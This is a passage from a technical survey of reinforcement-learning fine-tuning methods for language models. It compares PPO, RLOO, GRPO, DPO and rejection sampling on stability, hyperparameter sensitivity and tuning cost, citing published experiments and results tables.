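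They compared the methods on Reddit summaries (TL;DR) and on helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues (HH). The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each model's answer to a reference answer.

| Method | Value model | TL;DR, Pythia 6.9B (%) | HH, Pythia 6.9B (%) | HH, Llama 7B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Yes | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| Vanilla policy gradient | Yes | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| REINFORCE with a running average | No | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
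| RLOO, 2 answers per prompt | No | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| RLOO, 4 answers per prompt | No | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |

RLOO did best in all three columns, but removing the value model explains little of its lead. Vanilla policy gradient, which is PPO with $\lambda=1$ and no clipping, still trains a value model, yet its win rate on Llama was 20 points higher than PPO's. Replacing the value model with a running average of past rewards, and treating the whole answer as one action, added only 3 points. Comparing several answers to the same prompt added another 7 to 9. Removing the value model also made the smallest difference in the other two columns.

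PPO may also have been poorly tuned. Ahmadian's team tried two learning rates for PPO and three for RLOO, whereas Kazemnejad and colleagues also tried two batch sizes (256 and 512 answers) and both one and two passes over each batch for their PPO baseline. On Llama, the answers from Ahmadian's PPO model averaged only 16.5 tokens, compared with about 60 for RLOO. Such short answers suggest that something went wrong in that run, and they would probably lose when a judge picks the more helpful answer.

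Ahmadian and colleagues compared the robustness of RLOO with that of fine-tuning on the best-scoring of several answers. RLOO reached higher rewards under a strong penalty (β as high as 1) and lost less when they added random noise to the rewards. They didn't include PPO in these tests, so the results don't show whether RLOO is less sensitive than PPO.

Whether removing the value model makes tuning easier also depends on the starting model, because a weak one can make GRPO unreliable even with good settings. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) applied GRPO to a 1-billion-parameter model at different points in its pretraining. After only 4 billion of the planned 50 billion tokens, GRPO raised accuracy on grade-school mathematics from about 2% to 18%, so reinforcement learning can work from a weak start. But between 4 and 10 billion tokens, some seeds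 failed to improve at all, and the reported gains exclude those runs.

### Comparisons with a well-tuned PPO

Later results don't consistently favour methods without a value model. In Yuan's experiments, described earlier, GRPO easily beat standard PPO on AIME, but PPO with a pretrained value model and separate values of λ did even better. A good value model can be worth having, although getting one took extra training and more settings.

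The evidence on preference-style rewards is also mixed. In the sweep by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, GRPO's results varied less between settings than PPO's. But in the runs repeated with five seeds, PPO gained more reward across the range of KL divergence.

### Which GRPO settings still matter?

Chen and colleagues, whose six-setting search was described earlier, first changed one GRPO setting at a time. They trained a Qwen-2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters on grade-school mathematics and kept the other settings at the defaults recommended by veRL, a widely used training library. The learning rate had the largest effect, with accuracy rising up to a rate of about 10⁻⁶ and then falling.

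That peak depended partly on the schedule. At learning rates of 2 × 10⁻⁶ and 5 × 10⁻⁶, a cosine schedule gave better results than a constant one. A team that tuned the learning rate under a constant schedule could therefore choose a value too low for a cosine schedule, and they can't discover this by changing only one setting at a time.

Most other settings also had a clear effect, but changing the KL coefficient between 0.0005 and 0.005 made little difference. This is consistent with the sharp thresholds that other teams found with PPO, because Chen's team tested only a tenfold range of weak penalties and used automatically checked answers, so the policy had no learned reward model to exploit.

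### What a search costs

Chen and colleagues then searched over all six settings together using Bayesian optimisation, in which a statistical model predicts the accuracy of untried combinations from the results so far. The method runs the combination with the largest expected improvement relative to the resources it needs, then updates the predictions.

Three shortcuts make each trial cheaper:

- **A proxy model.** Trials use a model from the same family with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters. The full-sized model is trained only with the best settings found.
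- **Early stopping.** A trial ends if, for five steps in a row, the KL divergence grows by more than 15%, the reward falls by more than 10%, or the reward stays at zero.
- **Saved progress.** Every combination gets a short trial first, and promising ones continue from where they stopped.

On Qwen-2.5 7B, a trial with the proxy took 0.59 hours on average, compared with 8.8 hours for random search, which trains the full model every time, and 2.2 hours for BOHB, an existing method that gives weak hyperparameter combinations less training. Each search had 48 hours, enough for about 5 random trials, 22 with BOHB or 81 with the proxy if no time is set aside for the final run.

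The table shows average accuracy on four tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge.

| Model | Default settings | Random search | BOHB | Proxy search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 58.63 | 64.80 | 71.79 | 72.97 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 75.92 | 77.58 | 78.13 | 79.65 |
| Qwen-3 14B | 81.19 | – | – | 82.85 |

Tuning improved Llama by 14 points but Qwen-3 by less than 2. On competition mathematics, Llama's accuracy rose from 22.99% to 48.64%. A team that tried only the default settings might have concluded that GRPO barely works on Llama. The models come from different families and Qwen-3 had less room to improve, so the results don't show that larger models need less tuning.

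Most of Llama's 14-point gain came from the hyperparameter search itself, since BOHB achieved 13 of those points without a proxy. With Qwen-2.5 7B, the search helped more on the hardest competition problems, where accuracy rose from 38.8% to 46.1%, than on the easiest, where it rose from 91.1% to 91.3%.

For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, 48 hours on two GPUs is only about 96 GPU-hours, which many teams can afford. But the best settings for the proxy may not suit the full model. When Chen's team compared five combinations on both, the rankings had a correlation of 0.90, which means that only one pair of neighbours swapped places. Five is a small sample, though, and the exceptions involved the learning rate, the setting that matters most. Rates above 5 × 10⁻⁶ could look good on the proxy and still make the larger model overfit. The KL coefficient transferred well, mainly because it had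 little effect.

### Final level or speed?

A short trial can also mislead by rewarding settings that merely learn quickly. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to separate speed from the final level. They started with GRPO without a KL penalty and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics. For each version, they fitted a curve to the share of held-out problems solved after $C$ GPU-hours:

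$$R_C=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

Here $R_0$ is the starting level and $A$ is the ceiling the run approaches. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the GPU-hours needed for half the total gain, and $B$ controls how steeply the curve rises. Three runs of the same recipe had ceilings within about 0.015 of one another, so Khatri's team treated differences below 0.02 as noise.

| Choice | Effect |
|---|---|
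| 32-bit numbers in the model's last layer | Raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 |
| Loss function | GSPO and CISPO had much higher ceilings than DAPO |
| Upper clip limit in DAPO | Ceiling rose with the limit, then fell |
| Batch size of 2,048 instead of 768 | Raised the ceiling from 0.610 to 0.645, but slowed learning |
| Longer answers (32,000 tokens instead of 14,000) | Raised the ceiling from 0.610 to 0.645, but slowed learning |
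| Method of normalising advantages | Little effect |
| More answers per prompt, with fewer prompts | Little effect |

Using 32-bit numbers helped because it reduced the training–inference mismatch. The result on normalisation seems to conflict with *Part I*, but that paper also found little difference on hard problems. Khatri's team may have used problems that kept the scores spread out in the same way.

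A short trial can favor the wrong batch size. By the fitted curves, a run with a batch of 768 has made 79% of its eventual gain after 5,000 GPU-hours, while a run with a batch of 2,048 has made 21%. A team that stopped there would choose the smaller batch and end up with the lower ceiling. Chen's early trials carry the same risk of misleading, although that search kept the batch size fixed.

Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices in a recipe called ScaleRL and then reversed them one at a time. These reversals mostly affected training speed and hardly moved the performance ceiling. Even 32-bit precision, which had mattered a lot in the original version, made little difference in the dense 8-billion-parameter model, though it still helped in a larger mixture-of-experts model. ByteDance's VAPO recipe, which has a value model, was much more sensitive to such changes, and removing one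 component lowered its score by up to 49 points.

The loss function explains part of ScaleRL's tolerance to hyperparameter choices. GRPO and DAPO inherit PPO's clipping, which can remove a token's gradient. ScaleRL's loss, CISPO, instead caps the probability ratio and uses it as a weight, so every token keeps its gradient. Caps of 4, 5 and 8 gave about the same results, whereas DAPO's performance ceiling depended on its exact clip limit. Ahmadian's team had found that removing clipping did no harm, but they took only two gradient steps per batch, so the policy stayed close to the one that generated the answers. Khatri's runs used answers up to eight updates old, and clipping matters more as the gap between the two policies grows.

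Without these changes, GRPO was unstable over long runs. A version based on DeepSeek's recipe broke down after about 6,000 GPU-hours. Khatri's team traced many such failures to answers that ran past the length limit. At a batch size of 768, training usually became unstable when 10–15% of answers were cut off, and it did not recover on its own. ScaleRL kept the share of cut-off answers below 5% for most of training, and a run of 100,000 GPU-hours closely followed the curve fitted to its first half.

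These results come from math problems, and to a lesser extent programming problems, with automatically checked answers. Khatri and colleagues tested neither PPO with a value model nor a reward model trained on human preferences, so ScaleRL's stability may not carry over to RLHF.

### Settings that don't transfer

Good settings for one model can be poor for another, even with the same algorithm. In *Part I*, a 4-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model did best with an upper clip range of 0.32, the highest value tested, while an 8-billion-parameter one did best at 0.28. For models that were only pretrained, raising the upper clip range had little effect on entropy and could reduce accuracy. These models also did better when the loss weighted every token equally, while instruction-tuned models usually did better when it weighted every answer equally.

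Settings can transfer even less well between algorithms. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) catalogues failed runs and their likely causes. This single-author handbook is based on runs with one to eight GPUs and automatically checked rewards. It is a useful record of what can go wrong, but it can't show how common each failure is. It also warns against relying on single seeds and small tests. One of its search agents scored 66.7% on about 36 questions, but that result did not hold up on 500. With 36 questions, the standard error alone is about 8 percentage points.

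For GRPO on a 14-billion-parameter model, Verma recommends learning rates between 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶, close to the peak Chen's team found. A rate of 10⁻⁵ made smaller models collapse. The handbook attributes some late collapses to constant learning rates and recommends a cosine schedule for long runs, which also fits Chen's results.

GSPO is the clearest example of the risk in copying settings from another method. GRPO computes the ratio of new to old probability for each token, while GSPO uses one ratio for the whole answer, the geometric mean of the token ratios. Increases and decreases partly cancel in this average, so it usually stays much closer to 1 and needs a far narrower clip range. Verma reports that using GRPO's clip value of 0.2 with GSPO made the loss invalid at the first step, and recommends about 0.0003.

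The mismatch in scale is real, but the clip range may not have caused that failure. At the first update after sampling, every ratio should be close to 1, so neither limit should have any effect. Khatri's team also found that Verma's value of 0.0003 isn't a safe default. On the team's 8-billion-parameter model, values on the scale of 0.0001, which GSPO's developers had used, worked poorly, while 0.004 and 0.005 both worked well. These better values were more than ten times Verma's, though small changes around them hardly mattered.

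GSPO was also unstable at times, even though it tolerates different clip ranges. Verma ranks it among the most stable methods for mixture-of-experts models, but several of Khatri's GSPO runs suddenly got worse partway through training. Restarting from an earlier checkpoint fixed the problem for the 8-billion-parameter model. Repeated restarts failed on a larger mixture-of-experts model, and the team found no bug that would explain the problem.

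## Do DPO and training on filtered samples avoid the problem?

RLOO and GRPO don't use a value model, but they still train on noisy advantages from freshly sampled answers. DPO and rejection sampling use preference information with a loss much closer to that of SFT. DPO trains on a fixed set of preferred and rejected answers, while rejection sampling fine-tunes the model on the best of its own answers. Both remove several causes of PPO's instability, but DPO still needs careful tuning, and PPO has produced better models in some comparisons.

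### From the RLHF objective to the DPO loss

DPO starts from the same objective as PPO, expected reward minus a KL penalty. As shown earlier, the optimal policy for a reward $r$ is the reference model reweighted by $e^{r/\beta}$ and divided by a constant $Z(x)$. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\,\big[h^*(y)+\log Z(x)\big],\qquad h^*(y)=\log\pi^*(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

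A policy therefore defines a reward, and a team can fit the policy to the preference data without fitting a reward model first. The reward model's loss depends only on the difference between two answers' scores, so $Z(x)$ cancels, which leaves

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)\big],\qquad \Delta=h_\theta(y_w)-h_\theta(y_l).$$

Here $h_\theta$ is the same log-ratio as $h^*$, but for the policy in training. The margin $\Delta$ measures how much more training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer than that of the rejected one. It starts at zero, which gives a loss of 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, $\Delta$ rises to 1.39, and with $\beta=0.1$ the loss falls to 0.63. Both answers exist before training begins, so the code only has to compute their probabilities.

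### Fine-tuning on the best samples

Rejection sampling draws several answers to each prompt from the policy, scores them with the reward model, and fine-tunes the policy on the highest-scoring answer with the ordinary SFT loss. This process can repeat with the updated policy. SuperHF is a version with a KL penalty, and its runs failed far less often than PPO's.

The number of answers per prompt, $n$, limits how far one round can move the policy. A model that imitated the best of $n$ answers perfectly would have a KL divergence of at most $\ln n-(n-1)/n$ from the model that generated them. This bound is 0.64 for four answers and 1.84 for 16. The scale of the reward scores doesn't matter, because the code uses only their order.

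Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that best-of-n sampling, which selects the best of n answers, came close to their theoretical limit on reward, unlike PPO, GRPO and DPO. But the highest rewards required almost 10,000 answers per prompt, and they selected answers without training a model to imitate them.

The table compares the two methods with the causes of instability described in earlier sections.

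| Cause of instability in PPO | DPO | Rejection sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy advantages | Removed | Removed |
| Value model | Removed | Removed |
| Data that change with the policy | Removed | Only between rounds |
| Errors in the reward model | No separate model, but errors in the preference data remain | Remain |
| Pushing answers down | Remains | Removed |
| Sensitivity to β | Remains | Removed, unless the team adds a KL penalty |
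| Sensitivity to the learning rate | Remains | Remains |

Rejection sampling gives up the information in bad answers, a loss that reduced accuracy in the experiments by Le Roux's team.

### How sensitive is DPO to its settings?

In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on grids of learning rates and β values. On the 4-billion-parameter model, the best and worst of 16 combinations differed by about 295 Elo points, which means the best would win 84.5% of direct comparisons with the worst. The best combination improved on the SFT model by 176 points, so the worst ended roughly 120 points below it.

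Good settings also transferred poorly between models and datasets. The combination that worked best on the 1.7-billion-parameter model was the worst of the nine shared combinations on the 4-billion-parameter one. When Mahadik's team switched to another preference dataset, the best combination from the first dataset came last on the two largest models.

Validation loss was a poor guide to the best run, unlike in SFT runs that differ only in learning rate and batch size. On average, the run with the lowest loss performed about halfway between the best and the worst. Early test scores were more useful. Their ranking of the runs after 30% of training had a correlation of 0.63 to 0.90 with the final ranking, so a team can stop weak runs early. Each combination had only one seed, so chance may account for some of the spread.

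Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, explains part of the difficulty. The gradient of the loss with respect to the margin is

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}}{\partial\Delta}=-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta).$$

Here β has two effects. Inside $\sigma$, it determines how large the margin must grow before the push fades. The push falls to a tenth of its starting size at a margin of about 29 when $\beta=0.1$, and about 294 when $\beta=0.01$. In front of $\sigma$, β multiplies the whole gradient, so lowering it also works like lowering the learning rate.

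The two effects can oppose each other. Kruzhilov trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with plain gradient descent. The KL divergence from the reference model peaked at 0.83 per token with β at 0.002 and was 0.54 with β at 0.01. When β was very small, the policy barely moved. Adam hides much of this effect by rescaling the gradients, though not at very small values of β.

The loss depends only on the product $\beta\Delta$, so runs with different values of β can have almost identical loss curves but very different policies. This may be one reason validation loss was misleading in the Qwen3 grids. It can't be the only reason, because the loss was still unreliable when Mahadik and colleagues compared learning rates at a fixed β.

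DPO was less sensitive in other tests. In dialogue training by Xu and colleagues, DPO's score stayed between 0.597 and 0.611 as β rose from 0.05 to 0.2, while PPO's varied much more. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) found that changing the learning rate or β made only a modest difference in judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. Both tests varied one setting at a time, and the second had one correct label per example, so neither rules out the larger effects in the Qwen3 grids.

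Researchers have tried to remove this sensitivity by adjusting β during training, as in β-DPO and ε-DPO, two variants described in *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026). Changing β may have side effects, since *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) reports that runs ending at the same β by different routes produced measurably different models. SimPO, another variant, needs no reference model but has two settings, β and γ, that *ξ-DPO* (2026) describes as difficult to choose.

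### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

The DPO loss can fall while both the preferred and rejected answers become less likely, because it depends only on the gap between their log-probabilities. Suppose the preferred answer's probability drops from 0.10 to 0.05 and the rejected answer's drops from 0.10 to 0.001. The gap grows by 3.9, so the loss improves, but the lost probability goes to answers outside the pair.

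Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on a single prompt to prefer "No" to "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten choices of prompt. "Yes" was among the tokens that gained the most probability.

A simplified model shows how this can happen. A language model computes each token's logit by multiplying a hidden vector by a vector for that token. Suppose each vector were a single number, with −2 for "Never", −1 for "No" and 1 for "Yes". Raising the hidden number by 1 changes the three logits by −2, −1 and 1. "No" becomes more likely relative to "Never", as intended, but "Yes" becomes more likely relative to both. Real models use vectors with many dimensions, and Razin and colleagues show that displacement is worse when a model represents the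 two answers in similar ways.

They also found displacement in safety training. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two answers to each unsafe prompt, then used DPO to train it to prefer refusals. In more than 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals. DPO reduced the refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%. The model wrote these answers itself, so training on a model's own answers doesn't prevent displacement.

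Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the most distinct representations prevented the drop. Adding an SFT loss on the preferred answer also prevented it, but filtering raised the refusal rate more. Razin's team do not claim that harmful displacement is universal, and DPO has improved many chat models despite it. Rejection sampling avoids this failure because minimizing its loss directly makes the chosen answers more likely.

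### Does PPO produce better models?

Xu and colleagues argue that DPO has another weakness, because its loss does not account for answers missing from the data. Suppose the reference model writes A and B half the time each and never writes C, and the data contain one comparison, in which A beats B. A policy that writes A 10% of the time and C 90% of the time minimises the DPO loss. PPO's KL penalty would rule this policy out. Real reference models give every answer some probability, so in practice the penalty only makes such answers less likely.

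They compared the methods on dialogue, safety and programming, using the Llama models described earlier. In iterative DPO, the policy generates new answers, a reward model or program tests label them, and training continues on the new pairs. The helpfulness scores are relative to a public model.

| Task | SFT | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, reward score | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
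| Safety, safe answers (%) | 52.1 | 95.8 | 99.9 | 99.5 |
| Safety, helpfulness | −2.12 | −2.86 | −2.96 | 1.69 |
| APPS, introductory problems solved (%) | 38.6 | – | 34.2 | 44.4 |
| CodeContest, problems solved with 10 submissions (%) | 15.2 | 0.0 | 3.2 | 22.4 |

Human raters preferred PPO's dialogue answers in 45% of comparisons and DPO's in 29%, and rated the rest as ties. The gap was much larger in programming, where both versions of DPO did worse than the SFT model.

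However, the tuning was unequal. Xu's team gave PPO the three improvements described earlier, but for DPO they varied the batch size and kept the learning rate at 10⁻⁶ in all the main comparisons. The DPO model that solved no CodeContest problems wrote meaningless code, which looks like the result of a failed training run that a lower learning rate might have prevented.

DPO also depended more than PPO on the model it started from. In the safety experiments, fine-tuning first on safe answers from the preference dataset raised DPO's share of safe answers from 55.4% to 71.8%. PPO's share was above 99% either way. DPO reached the 95.8% in the table only after the team also removed pairs in which both answers were safe or both were unsafe.

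*Unpacking DPO and PPO* offers a more even comparison. Ivison and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model with both methods on five preference datasets. They tried three learning rates and three values of β for DPO. For PPO, they tried four values of β, several batch sizes and up to three epochs. PPO scored 0.7 points higher on average, on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Category | PPO's lead over DPO (points) |
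|---|---|
| Coding | 2.9 |
| Safety | 2.3 |
| Reasoning | 1.3 |
| Instruction following | 0.1 |
| Factuality | −0.1 |
| Truthfulness | −2.5 |

The difference was statistically significant, but the choice of data mattered far more. DPO's average score ranged from 54.7 to 61.0 across the five datasets. The paper also reports two different averages for the same PPO set-up, 62.2 and 61.7, and the gap between them is almost as large as PPO's lead over DPO.

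PPO was more sensitive than DPO to the training setup in these experiments. Training for more than one epoch occasionally made PPO collapse, whereas DPO was trained for three. In a follow-up on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, PPO with a large reward model scored 65.8, compared with 64.1 for DPO. When Ivison's team changed only the mix of training prompts, PPO's score fell to 58.9, below the SFT model's 61.3.

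### Seventeen algorithms on the same budget

Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, gave each of seventeen algorithms the same hyperparameter search budget. They trained 2-billion-parameter Gemma models on Reddit summaries and on helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues. For each algorithm, they planned to test three learning rates (10⁻⁷, 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵), three weights for the KL penalty (0.05, 0.1 and 0.3) and three values of one algorithm-specific setting. The project took more than 3,500 runs.

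The table shows how often a 7-billion-parameter judge preferred each method's best model to the SFT model. IPO is a variant of DPO that uses a squared loss.

| Method | Summaries (%) | Dialogues (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75 | 68 |
| DPO | 69 | 69 |
| REINFORCE with a baseline | 69 | 69 |
| IPO | 69 | 51 |
| Fine-tuning on the best of n answers | 68 | 58 |
| REINFORCE | 64 | 67 |
| Rejection sampling optimization | 61 | 66 |
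| PPO | 58 | 59 |

Each win rate comes from 200 prompts, so its standard error is about 3.5 points, and Spangher and colleagues estimate that the judge was right only 70% of the time. Small differences in the ranking are therefore unreliable, but PPO was about 10 points behind DPO on both tasks.

The equal budget did not tune every method equally well, because methods with fewer settings had a larger share of them tuned. PPO's third setting was the sampling temperature, so the search left out the clip range, $\lambda$ and the value model's learning rate. Most methods also did best at the lowest learning rate tested, so even lower rates may work better. The results are a fair guide to what a team can expect from a small search, but not to what PPO can achieve with more tuning.

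The DPO in this study also differed from the standard version by collecting new preferences during training. Its high rank therefore supports combining a simple loss with fresh answers rather than training on a fixed dataset.

### Is a simpler loss worth a small drop in quality?

The best argument for DPO is that it trains faster. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, a PPO run took three days and its reward model another 10 hours, while DPO took nine hours. If both used the same hardware, a team could test nine DPO settings in the time PPO needs for one. A larger batch of prompts cut PPO's training time from 60 hours to 12, but it also lowered PPO's average score from 61.7 to 61.1, almost the same as DPO's 61.0.

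Supporters of online training can reply that a small average difference hides large ones on particular tasks. PPO can also learn from prompts without preference labels and from answers outside the original dataset. Newly generated answers seem to explain much of PPO's lead in dialogue, since iterative DPO closed about 60% of the gap between DPO and PPO in experiments by Xu's team. But iterative DPO needs a reward model and training data that changes, so it has some of the problems that standard DPO avoids.

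PPO's measured advantage on ordinary chat preferences is small, so a team with little computing power has good reason to choose DPO and put the resources it saves into better data and a search over learning rates. The case for online training is stronger in programming, where tests can check the answers and PPO's advantage was much larger.

Published recipes partly follow this division. Tulu 3 and the 2025 Olmo recipe use DPO for preferences, as Llama 3 did earlier. Mahadik and colleagues used Olmo's public preference data for their main experiments. Olmo's developers also use reinforcement learning on tasks that software can check, such as mathematics and programming, and on general chat prompts, where a language model scores the answers. These are all openly released models, so they are weak evidence of what companies with closed models do.
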